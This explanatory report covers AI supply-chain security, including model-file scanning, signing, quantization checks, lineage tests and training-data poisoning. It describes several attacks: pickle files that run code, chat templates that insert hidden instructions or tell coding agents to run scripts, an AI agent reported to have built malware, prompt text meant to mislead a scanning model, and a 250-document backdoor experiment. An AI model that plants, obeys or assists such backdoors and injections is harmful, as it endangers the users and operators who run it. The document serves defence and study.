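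The attackers combined three weaknesses. An automated workflow used the main project's privileges to run code from an outsider's proposed change. That code altered files in a cache. When the release workflow later reused the cache, the altered files gave the attackers access to its temporary identity token, which they used to publish the packages. The packages' attestations were valid and correctly identified the project's repository, workflow and build service.

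The security company StepSecurity said that the packages carried valid attestations for SLSA Build Level 3, the highest build level, and Infosecurity Magazine and others repeated this. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance achieves only Level 2, and that the attack had violated all three isolation rules for Level 3. A service that met those rules would have blocked the altered cache.

SLSA has an obvious interest in defending its framework, but its argument is convincing because the attack depended on the kind of interference between builds that Level 3 prohibits. Still, if a security company can mistake a Level 2 build for a Level 3 one, a customer can too. A valid signature doesn't show which level a build meets, so the reviewer has to check what the build service guarantees. Moving to Level 3 can also shift trust to someone else. On GitHub, for example, developers currently reach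 it by using a shared workflow, so customers have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

Level 3 would probably not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM. The pipeline was already set to build malicious source code, so the attacker did not need to interfere with another build or steal the build service's signing key. Even a perfectly isolated service would have built the same malware. StepSecurity and SLSA agree that an attestation shows which process made a file, but whether the file is safe depends on the source and on who controls the process.

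### Checking the source, rebuilding and monitoring

Source attestations extend the record back to the code. Version 1.2 of SLSA includes a Source Track, which covers who was involved in a commit, whether the project's review requirements were met, and whether its protections against unreviewed changes were active. A customer can then require evidence about both the source and the build. In October, a rule that accepted only attested commits from LiteLLM's official repository would have rejected code from the lookalike. The rule would have given less protection against an attacker who used the two engineers' tokens to propose and approve a change in the official repository, because the record would have shown an apparently proper review.

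Few organisations can check every attestation for every dependency. SLSA therefore provides for a verification summary, a single verdict that a trusted party signs after checking the attestations. This makes the work manageable, but the customer depends on that party's judgement.

In an independent rebuild, another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines, so the result doesn't depend on the original build system. Customers can install that copy instead. If the build is reproducible, the two copies should be identical, and anyone can check this by comparing their hashes. A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have included the altered cache, so comparing the copies would have exposed the attack. A rebuild of LiteLLM from its official source would likewise have lacked the three malicious files. Rebuilding does not help when the malicious code is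 in the official source, because both copies will contain it. Reviewers can check some quantized models in the same way, by repeating the conversion.

Less exact comparisons are useful too. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared earlier releases with their source commits and listed 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images as matching. Doing this before each release would be more useful than after an attack.

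Monitoring can catch an attack that passes the other checks. The malware broke TanStack's own tests, so both workflow runs that published it to npm ended in failure. SLSA says that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the compromise from an outside researcher, who noticed it within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The malicious files still remained downloadable for hours, partly because npm restricts the removal of packages that others depend on, as devtake reports from TanStack's own account.

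LiteLLM also had a warning sign before its release, when the attacker conspicuously switched off the restrictions on the release repository. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used several identities elsewhere to avoid leaving such obvious traces in the logs. An immediate alert to someone whose account was not compromised could have given the company a chance to stop the release. Customers could also have watched their own systems for connections to the lookalike address, registered eight days before the attack, and for use of their cloud credentials from unfamiliar machines.

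## How does a reviewer check that a downloaded model file is safe to open?

Opening a model can run code, just as installing a library can. A repository on a model hub usually holds one or more very large files of weights and several small files, and an attacker can put instructions in most of them. Weights saved in the pickle format can run code while they load. Some repositories include Python files, which the loading software runs if the user agrees to trust them. Nearly every chat model also comes with a chat template, a small script that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads, and anyone who edits the template can insert instructions for the model.

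### Pickle and the safer alternatives

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file. The file is a list of steps for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scanning model files, groups the risky steps into importing something from a library, calling it, and altering an existing object. Harmless models need such steps too, for example to call the function that recreates a block of weights. A malicious file might instead import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command the attacker wrote. That command runs before anyone uses the model, with all the permissions of whoever opened the file.

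Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 because loading a model file in the older pickle format can run malicious code. A safetensors file holds the weight values and a description of their layout, with no code for Python to run. The format covers only the weights, so the reviewer still has to check the repository's Python files and chat template. Many publishers also leave an old pickle copy beside the safetensors file, and the reviewer should make sure nobody loads it.

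GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, also avoids pickle, but programs that read it can still have bugs. *Bleeding Llama* describes a GGUF file whose header declared more data than the file contained. A server that relied on the header filled the gap with leftover data from its memory, which could include keys and users' chats. A defender can catch such a file by comparing the declared sizes with the real ones.

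For models that exist only as pickle, the main protection is restricted loading. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, has a loader that refuses any import outside a short approved list, and this loader has been the default since version 2.6. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this restriction on 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed something the list did not allow. Users of those models have to extend the list or switch the restriction off, and some libraries switch it off for them. The paper's own tool, which uses a library's source code to work out what its models should need, loaded 79.8% of the harmless models in the paper's test and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

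Restricted loading is well worth leaving on, but it doesn't guarantee that a file is safe. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports malicious files that both the scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader accepted.

Pickle is becoming less common among new models. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, and Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first study includes older repositories and relies on file extensions, while the second covers only new repositories and checks further when a file has no scan result, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure a fall over one year. The 9.3% includes models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a reviewer can't assume that a publisher who uses pickle is careless.

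### How file scanners work, and how often they are wrong

A scanner examines a model file before anyone opens it. Antivirus programs compare the file with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Pickle scanners read the file's instructions without running them and check the imports against a list. Some use a denylist of dangerous functions and miss any that aren't on it, while others use an allowlist of safe functions and flag everything else, including much that is harmless. Structural checks test whether the file has the expected size and layout.

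Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They calculated error rates only over files that each scanner successfully processed.

| Scanner | Method | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a denylist | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
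| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Traces the steps, then a language model judges them | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The miss rates understate how many malicious files the scanners failed to identify, because they exclude files that a scanner couldn't read. ModelScan wrongly passed seven malicious files, and its 8.4% miss rate implies that it scanned only 83 of the 92. Counting the nine it didn't scan, it failed to identify 16, or about 17%. PickleScan's 0% miss rate also excludes at least seven malicious files that it couldn't scan. An organisation should treat "could not scan" as a reason to reject a file.

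Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan, had labelled 21 of the files in the survey of new repositories "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them manually and found all 21 harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function for an ordinary reason. A reviewer who keeps getting false alarms will probably start to approve flagged files without checking them.

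DITTO does better because it looks at how a model uses a function as well as the function's name. Its accuracy depends on the language model that makes the judgement. When the researchers switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO caught the one attack of this kind that the researchers describe, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might succeed. They also assembled the test set themselves, so the results may overstate DITTO's accuracy.

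Scanners have missed malicious files outside the laboratory as well. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another, which stayed online for three days in March 2026 and had 108 downloads. Opening it gave an outsider control of the machine. Every scanner on the site either reported no issue or had not finished, because the attacker had packaged the file in an old format that PyTorch could open but the scanners could not. A size check would have caught the file, which was only 10.2 kilobytes, while a real model of the stated design would have needed hundreds of megabytes.

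Hugging Face may leave a model available for anyone to download even after correctly flagging it as unsafe. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found one such model in May. An organisation that relies on Hugging Face's scans therefore needs its own rule to block flagged files.

### Python files that the user agrees to trust

Some models have a design that the standard loading software doesn't support, so their publishers include Python files that define it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these files only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Once the setting is on, the publisher's code can do anything on the computer that the user can.

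Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). They ran four common malware and model scanners on the code they had collected, and the scanners flagged nothing in the parts that run during loading. This is only weak evidence that the code is safe, because those scanners mainly examine saved model files, not Python source. General code analysers did find weaknesses, mostly minor bad habits. Of the five model hubs in the study, only Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically, and none fully isolated the code when it ran.

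The reviewer therefore has to read the Python files, which is manageable if few of the organisation's models need them. The reviewer should then pin the exact version, because the publisher can change the code later. Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers confused pinning with trusting, and others thought the setting that lets a model run its own code only allowed the software to read the model's description. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw in Transformers that let a model run code even with this setting off, so the loading library also needs to be up to date.

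*The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a November 2026 post by the security firm JFrog, described an attack that relied on this setting. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a fake Llama model on 24 November. The model's configuration pointed the loading software to Python files that stole passwords and keys and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The attacker also put the same code in two pickle files and tried to run code through the chat template. PyTorch's default settings would have blocked the pickle files, and Transformers would have contained the template, but neither protection helps a user who has agreed to trust the Python files.

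Five hours later the same account published a second model that contained no weights. It had no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A reviewer could have noticed that a supposed language model had no weights, and an operator could have noticed a model server uploading to Hugging Face when it only needed to download. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the malware and leaked its own keys by testing the malware on itself. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

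### Chat templates

A chat template marks which words in a conversation come from the user, the assistant and the operator. It is a program with conditions and loops, and the one for Google's Gemma is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. A GGUF file stores the template with the weights, and the template runs again for every reply.

Older attacks used templates to run code on the computer, and the usual defence is to run templates in a restricted environment. This doesn't help against a template that only adds text. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add hidden instructions whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across 18 models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared and did not measurably change otherwise. The developer's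 original weights were unchanged. Filters that screen the user's message could not detect the added text because the template inserted it afterwards.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of these models to Hugging Face, and the site's scans didn't flag them. They suggest comparing a model's template with the one its original developer published. Many differences will be harmless, since organisations often adapt templates for their own software, but the comparison leaves the reviewer only a few changed lines to read. The reviewer has to take the template from the downloaded file, because a repository's web page can display a clean template while the file contains a different one, as Pillar Security warned in 2025. An operator can also set the serving software to ignore the built-in template and use a reviewed copy.

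### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

The largest search for tampered templates so far took place on 26 November 2026, when Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün reported the results in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a post on the security site Malspark.

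Three of the models targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The other two had a remote-control program for Windows attached after the weights. Software that loads GGUF files ignores this extra data, so both models worked normally. The safetensors loader rejects files with unexplained extra bytes.

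ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives the timeline for those two. The account created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded the models with clean templates. On 26 November it changed the templates so that the model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the models, though an attentive user might have been suspicious of the unrequested command.

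A reviewer who checked the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. If the organisation's servers then kept fetching the latest version, they would have downloaded the altered template under the same approved name. Pinning the file's hash prevents this, because the template is part of the GGUF file. A safetensors model keeps its template in a separate file, so a hash of the weights alone would not reveal the change. The reviewer needs to pin the whole repository to one saved version instead. The pinned GGUF file would still have contained the hidden program, but with nothing to start it. A reviewer could have found the program on the first day by checking whether the file was longer than it should have been according to its header.

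The word "Victims" in Düzgün's title probably overstates the harm. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and some downloads came before the templates changed. Loading the files did no harm unless a user also ran the command or gave an agent permission to run commands.

A count of five in 3.27 million suggests that openly malicious templates are rare on Hugging Face, but it doesn't measure an organisation's chance of downloading a malicious model of any kind. The scan counted models that were online on one day, so it could not include JFrog's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days before. The count of five GGUF models also leaves out malware in ordinary scripts, like that in the fake copy of an OpenAI release that HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed in May. That repository showed more than 200,000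 downloads before its removal. The Hacker News (2026) reported suspicions that somebody had inflated the number, which is a good reason not to treat popularity as a sign of safety.

Other counts differ because they used different methods. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* found no malicious templates among about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026, but the survey downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it would have missed a program attached at the end. *Canary*, an undated audit by a little-known developer, lists 24 dangerous templates in 185,000 models. Of these, 20 could run code on unpatched software and four steered the model's answers. At least one is in a repository with "test" in its name, so some may be experiments rather than attacks. Even by the highest count, tampered templates are uncommon, and checking for them takes little effort.

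All these checks look for instructions that somebody has written into a file, so they can't find a backdoor that a model learned in training. A model with such a backdoor could come as safetensors, with its developer's original template and no Python files, and pass every scan described here.

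## How can a reviewer tell that a model is what its publisher says it is?

A model can be safe to open and still be mislabeled. Suppose a repository offers a 4-bit copy of a well-known company's model that somebody has fine-tuned for legal work. The reviewer needs to know whether this is the exact file the publisher released, which model it derives from, and whether each conversion was faithful. These questions need different evidence. A signature can identify the publisher's file. An outsider can sometimes check a conversion by repeating it and comparing the results, and can use statistical tests to look for signs of shared ancestry in two models' weights or answers.

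### Signing a whole model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, formalised a standard way to sign models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). One OMS signature covers all of a model's files, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file, including the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights.
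2. The program lists the hashes in a manifest and puts the list in a standard form, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. The program saves the signature in a separate file beside the model, so the method works with any model format.
4. Before using the model, the user decides which identity to trust, such as NVIDIA's certificate, and checks that the signature came from it.
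5. The user's program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

A publisher can sign its models with a long-lived key, but a thief who copies that key can sign malicious models too. The alternative is Sigstore, a free signing service where the publisher proves its identity through an ordinary login and receives a short-lived certificate, which it uses to sign the model. A public log records every signing, so the publisher can look for signatures it did not make.

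*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter it in between. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it. They also need to know which files the signature covers. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), organisations commonly sign only some of the files and treat templates and configuration as editable by anyone later.

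NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature proves that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match what Meta released. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. According to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tried a prototype that automatically signs models with the uploader's account. This is convenient for publishers, but anyone who takes over an account could upload a malicious model and get a valid signature for it.

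Fewer people seem to check signatures than make them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, widely used software for running models on clusters of machines. When a model is kept in ordinary online storage, KServe downloads it each time it starts another copy of the service, and nothing compares the files with an approved hash. Someone who broke into the storage could replace the model, and the service would start normally. Kliukovkin has proposed a check to KServe's developers. Hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate check afterwards added up to 53%, so speed is not a good reason to skip verification.

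Customers of a hosted model can't use a signature on a stored file to tell which model produced a particular answer. Sharif wants to solve this problem with a proposed internet standard.

### Repeating the conversion

Many people who run models on their own machines use quantized copies, and the person who made the copy is usually not the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe the resulting gap. The developer signs the full-precision weights, *W*, but the user runs a quantized file, *Q*. The conversion can be written as

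*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *T* is the conversion program and the other letters stand for everything that affects its output.

| Input | What it is | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | Full-precision weights | Often |
| *θ* | The recipe: how precisely to store each part of the model | The model card gives only a general name, but the file's header lists the details |
| *C* | Calibration data, which shows the program which weights matter most | Often, if the publisher shares the file |
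| *M* | Tokenizer, chat template and descriptive data | Yes, by copying them from the published file |
| *E* | Build environment: program version, compiler, type of processor and arithmetic settings | Rarely, and never in full |

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no GGUF weights. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly. All of them omitted the build environment, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. Nineteen model cards listed the version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, but none listed the compiler or the type of processor. The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198.

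Two people can honestly convert the same weights and get files with different hashes, because the converter's build environment can affect how it rounds. The converter divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, to be multiplied by a scale that the block shares. It searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some builds calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in a single operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This tiny difference can lead the converter to choose another scale, which changes the numbers in the file.

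These files may still be reproducible, despite the result of 0 out of 198. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, and reproduced only one using the information on the model cards. They then supplied two settings the cards had left out: whether the build used the single-rounding operation, and the detailed recipe. With these settings, seven files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers, and five matched on an Arm processor. Two of the three failures on Arm came from a different way of storing blocks of zeros, which did not affect the values. The third file failed on both processors. It came from an older version of llama.cpp, and the researchers never found the environment that had produced it.

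All four repositories came from one publisher who shares unusually complete information, so the seven-out-of-eight result can't be generalized to all GGUF files. It does show that sometimes little information is missing. A reviewer can read the recipe from the file's header and try a few likely environments. If none produces a match, that proves nothing, because the reviewer may not have tried the right environment.

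The calibration data is harder to replace. Liu and Tsai recalculated it for one model from the text the publisher had linked to. None of the 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's, and converting the model with the recalculated data changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights (tensors). The publisher therefore has to provide the original calibration file and its hash.

### Why a signature on *Q* is not enough

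To connect *Q* to *W*, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. A signature from the person who made *Q* would prove who approved the file, but a dishonest converter could add a backdoor and then sign the result. The developer's signature on *W* doesn't cover *Q*.

Liu and Tsai therefore propose that the converter sign a list of everything that went into the conversion. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. This is easiest if honest conversions always produce the same file. Turning off the single-rounding operation made the files identical across two kinds of computer for all four formats the researchers compared, with no measurable loss of quality. In September 2026, llama.cpp still did not turn it off by default.

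A reviewer could instead accept small differences and look only for suspicious ones. In the researchers' tests of this approach, legitimate conversions on different machines changed about 0.2% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts, and simple statistics could usually distinguish these changes from widespread random tampering. However, all three of their statistical checks missed a carefully targeted edit that made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact hash comparison would have detected it.

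Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. If an attacker has changed *m* of a file's *N* blocks and a verifier rebuilds *k* of them, the chance of finding a change is at most *km*/*N*. If the attacker changed 10 blocks out of a million, a verifier who rebuilds 10,000 blocks has at most a 10% chance of finding a change.

A match between the rebuilt and published files proves only that the conversion was honest. Attackers can prepare full-precision weights that look harmless but become harmful after ordinary quantization. An honest converter would turn those weights into a harmful file, and anyone who repeated the conversion would get the same file and report a match. The reviewer could notice the harm only by testing the quantized copy. Similarly, the calibration file's hash shows which file the converter used, but not whether that file was benign.

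The *W* that goes into a GGUF conversion is usually the converter's own 16-bit copy of the developer's weights, not the file the developer signed, so a reviewer also needs to check the earlier conversion that produced this copy. Liu and Tsai reproduced that conversion exactly for the one repository they tried, which suggests that outsiders could sometimes trace a quantized file back to the developer.

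### Testing a model's ancestry

A reviewer can't link a fine-tuned model to its parent by comparing hashes, because fine-tuning changes the model, and the model card usually depends on the publisher's word. The link matters for security because a model inherits some of its parent's weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research in which hostile prompts developed against a base model worked better on its descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models. A company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a particular model may also want to check that the vendor used it.

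Some tests compare two models' weights. Training starts from random numbers that leave traces in the finished model, so models that share a starting point are more alike than chance would explain. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests that calculate how likely such a similarity would be if the models had started separately. Among 210 pairs of open-weight models, the tests found every related pair, and they kept working after long fine-tuning. They fail if somebody changes the model's architecture or deliberately disguises the weights. Another test in the paper, which compares the models' internal activity, is more robust to both.

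*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method for testing whether two models are related. It removes the patterns that training produces in any network of their design, then compares what is left. On the paper's benchmarks, the method perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from unrelated models. It also correctly classified ten public LLaMA-2 models, three related and seven unrelated. These tests were small, and the method only works on models with compatible designs. Its score is the same whichever model is listed first, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first.

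Other tests compare only the models' answers, so they can be used on hosted models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports results for one such method on 176 models. It identified 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. This is accurate enough to check a claim about one suspected parent. In a search of a whole hub, however, comparing a model with 3.27 million unrelated models at the same error rate would produce more than 1,300 false matches, though a rate based on a single error is very uncertain.

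Further training is probably a bigger problem for tests of a model's answers than for tests of its weights, since people fine-tune a model to change its answers. Models can also give similar answers for reasons other than ancestry. For example, *TokenPrint* (2026) examined a group of models that included several with the same training data but separate weights. More closely related models generally gave more similar answers, but the paper concluded that answers could not reliably establish exact provenance.

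Researchers disagree about what counts as a descendant. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Thakur and Khoury treat the two models as unrelated because they share no weights. *Stemma* (2026), which presents a test based on answers, counts such pairs as related when it measures accuracy. A reviewer checking for inherited weights therefore needs a different test than a reviewer who suspects that a developer copied a rival's model.

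In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with those in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's. Huawei's AI laboratory denied this and said it had developed and trained the model itself. Outsiders had the weights but no independent record of the training. An attestation from a trusted training platform would have been much stronger evidence for Huawei than a denial. Statistical resemblance is also open to dispute, because people can disagree about how often unrelated models look alike. False accusations can have serious legal and reputational consequences, so *Stemma* compares how many true descendants different tests find when they wrongly flag no more than 1% of unrelated models.

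### How flagged models spread

Hugging Face shows warnings about risky models on the models' pages, but people may come across those models elsewhere. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mainly to see where other developers had used them.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Count |
|---|---|
| Public code repositories on GitHub | 5,040 |
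| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419, of which 43 were also flagged |
| Software packages, mostly container images | 185 |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

About 22% of the flagged models appeared in at least one GitHub repository. One was a small model that judges whether text is positive or negative. The database had flagged it because its pickle file could run code. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four of those had switched to the safetensors format, and most had never been scanned.

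These figures measure exposure, not successful attacks. Some of the references were in test code, and the most frequently mentioned model was one Hugging Face uses for testing. A flag can also be a false alarm, as Qin and colleagues found with the files they inspected. A developer who mentions a flagged model might load its safetensors copy instead of the pickle file.

The study probably misses part of the spread in other ways too. The researchers traced derivatives through tags in which publishers name their base model, so the count excludes derivatives whose publishers left out the tag. It also excludes private code.

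Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included checking the model's provenance or making it safe. Some organisations may do this elsewhere, for example before copying a model to an internal store. But in public code, developers often relied on the loading software's default security settings, and some turned protections off.

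A reviewer should look up a model's ancestors as well as the model itself. Whether a warning about an ancestor also applies to the model depends on the problem. A dangerous pickle file does not infect a descendant saved as safetensors, but a weakness in the weights can survive the conversion.

### Country of origin

A reviewer may also consider who made a model and which government can influence its maker. In a joint committee report in November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. They compared these models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that a model could be harder to remove because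 a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

American companies already use these models widely. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

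The best security argument for such a ban is that a reviewer can't read a model's weights and may not find a hidden behaviour by testing. The chairs warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A hostile government might be able to order a developer that answers to it to add a backdoor, and the developer's signature on the result would still be valid. It is then reasonable to consider who had the motive and opportunity to tamper, especially when a failure would cause serious harm.

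But a model's origin shows who could have altered it before release, not whether anyone did, whatever the country. Most of the attacks described earlier used stolen credentials, newly created accounts or lookalike repositories. A country rule could even reduce security if organisations skipped the checks that could catch such attacks because a model came from an approved country.

Chinese industry experts raised different objections in the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), saying that the inquiry was politically motivated and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Higher costs are a real disadvantage of a ban, but they aren't evidence against the security argument.

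Besides tampering, the chairs are concerned about dependence on Chinese suppliers, the transfer of data to China and criminals' use of powerful open-weight models. These concerns need different remedies. Running a downloaded model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, as the committees accept, but it does not remove a backdoor in the weights. Banning a model from federal contracts would not prevent a criminal from downloading it.

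A ban would also depend on the ancestry tests described above. If an American company fine-tuned a Chinese model and renamed it, an inspector with access to the weights could probably find the connection. If the company instead trained a new model on the Chinese model's answers, the inspector would probably find no connection by comparing weights, and whoever wrote the ban would have to decide whether the new model counted as Chinese.

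Disclosure would be a less drastic step. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the administration is considering making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, partly to discourage them from relying on those models. A rule requiring every supplier to name its base model and the exact version, whatever the country, would be more useful to a reviewer. It would help equally with a suspected backdoor in a Chinese model and a faulty file from an American one.

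## What can a review of training data establish, and what can it not see?

A model's ancestry doesn't show what else its developers trained it on. Two models with the same base can behave very differently if one learned from an insurer's own claims letters and the other from text a stranger prepared. A reviewer of training data tries to establish where the data came from and who could have changed it, then inspects the content. This is manageable for a small private dataset, such as the insurer's letters, but much harder for the web text behind a large language model.

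### Checking a dataset's history

The reviewer starts with the data's source and licence. The licence determines whether the developer may use the data. It doesn't establish that the data is safe, but it still matters for security because a missing or contradictory licence can be a sign that somebody copied the data from elsewhere. The reviewer then has to find the original.

The reviewer next checks the collection date and the hash of the snapshot, the fixed copy of the data used in training. A reviewer can use the hash to confirm that the file under review is the one the model was trained on. The file can only contain edits made by the collection date, so a copy of a website made in January is unaffected if an intruder took over the site in March.

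The reviewer also needs to know who labelled or generated the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. It adds that researchers have studied this route less than poisoned web pages. Often another model generates the examples, in which case the record should give that model's exact version and the instructions it was given.

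To check the filtering, the reviewer needs the filtering programs, their settings and a count of what they removed, and can rerun the programs on a sample to see whether the results match. Finally, the reviewer checks who could write to the dataset at any point between the original source and the training run. The same check applies to documents the system retrieves while running, but these can change after the review.

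| Check | Insurer's claims letters | Web-scale text |
|---|---|---|
| Source and licence | One archive and one contract | Millions of sites, many with no stated licence |
| Date and snapshot hash | One export, easy to hash | Copies from many dates, whose hashes say nothing about earlier tampering |
| Who wrote or labelled it | Known staff | Mostly unknown people, plus unknown models |
| Filtering | A contractor removed the names | Automatic filters, with nobody reading most of what passes |
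| Who could write to it | A few employees and the contractor | Anyone who can publish or edit a page |

The last row is the hardest to fix. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. A developer could document every Wikipedia page in its snapshot and still not know which editors were honest.

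### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, and they typically assumed that the attacker controlled about 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attacker needs that much.

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens (pieces of words) of training text per weight, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual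 amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is and rises sharply when the text turns into nonsense. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

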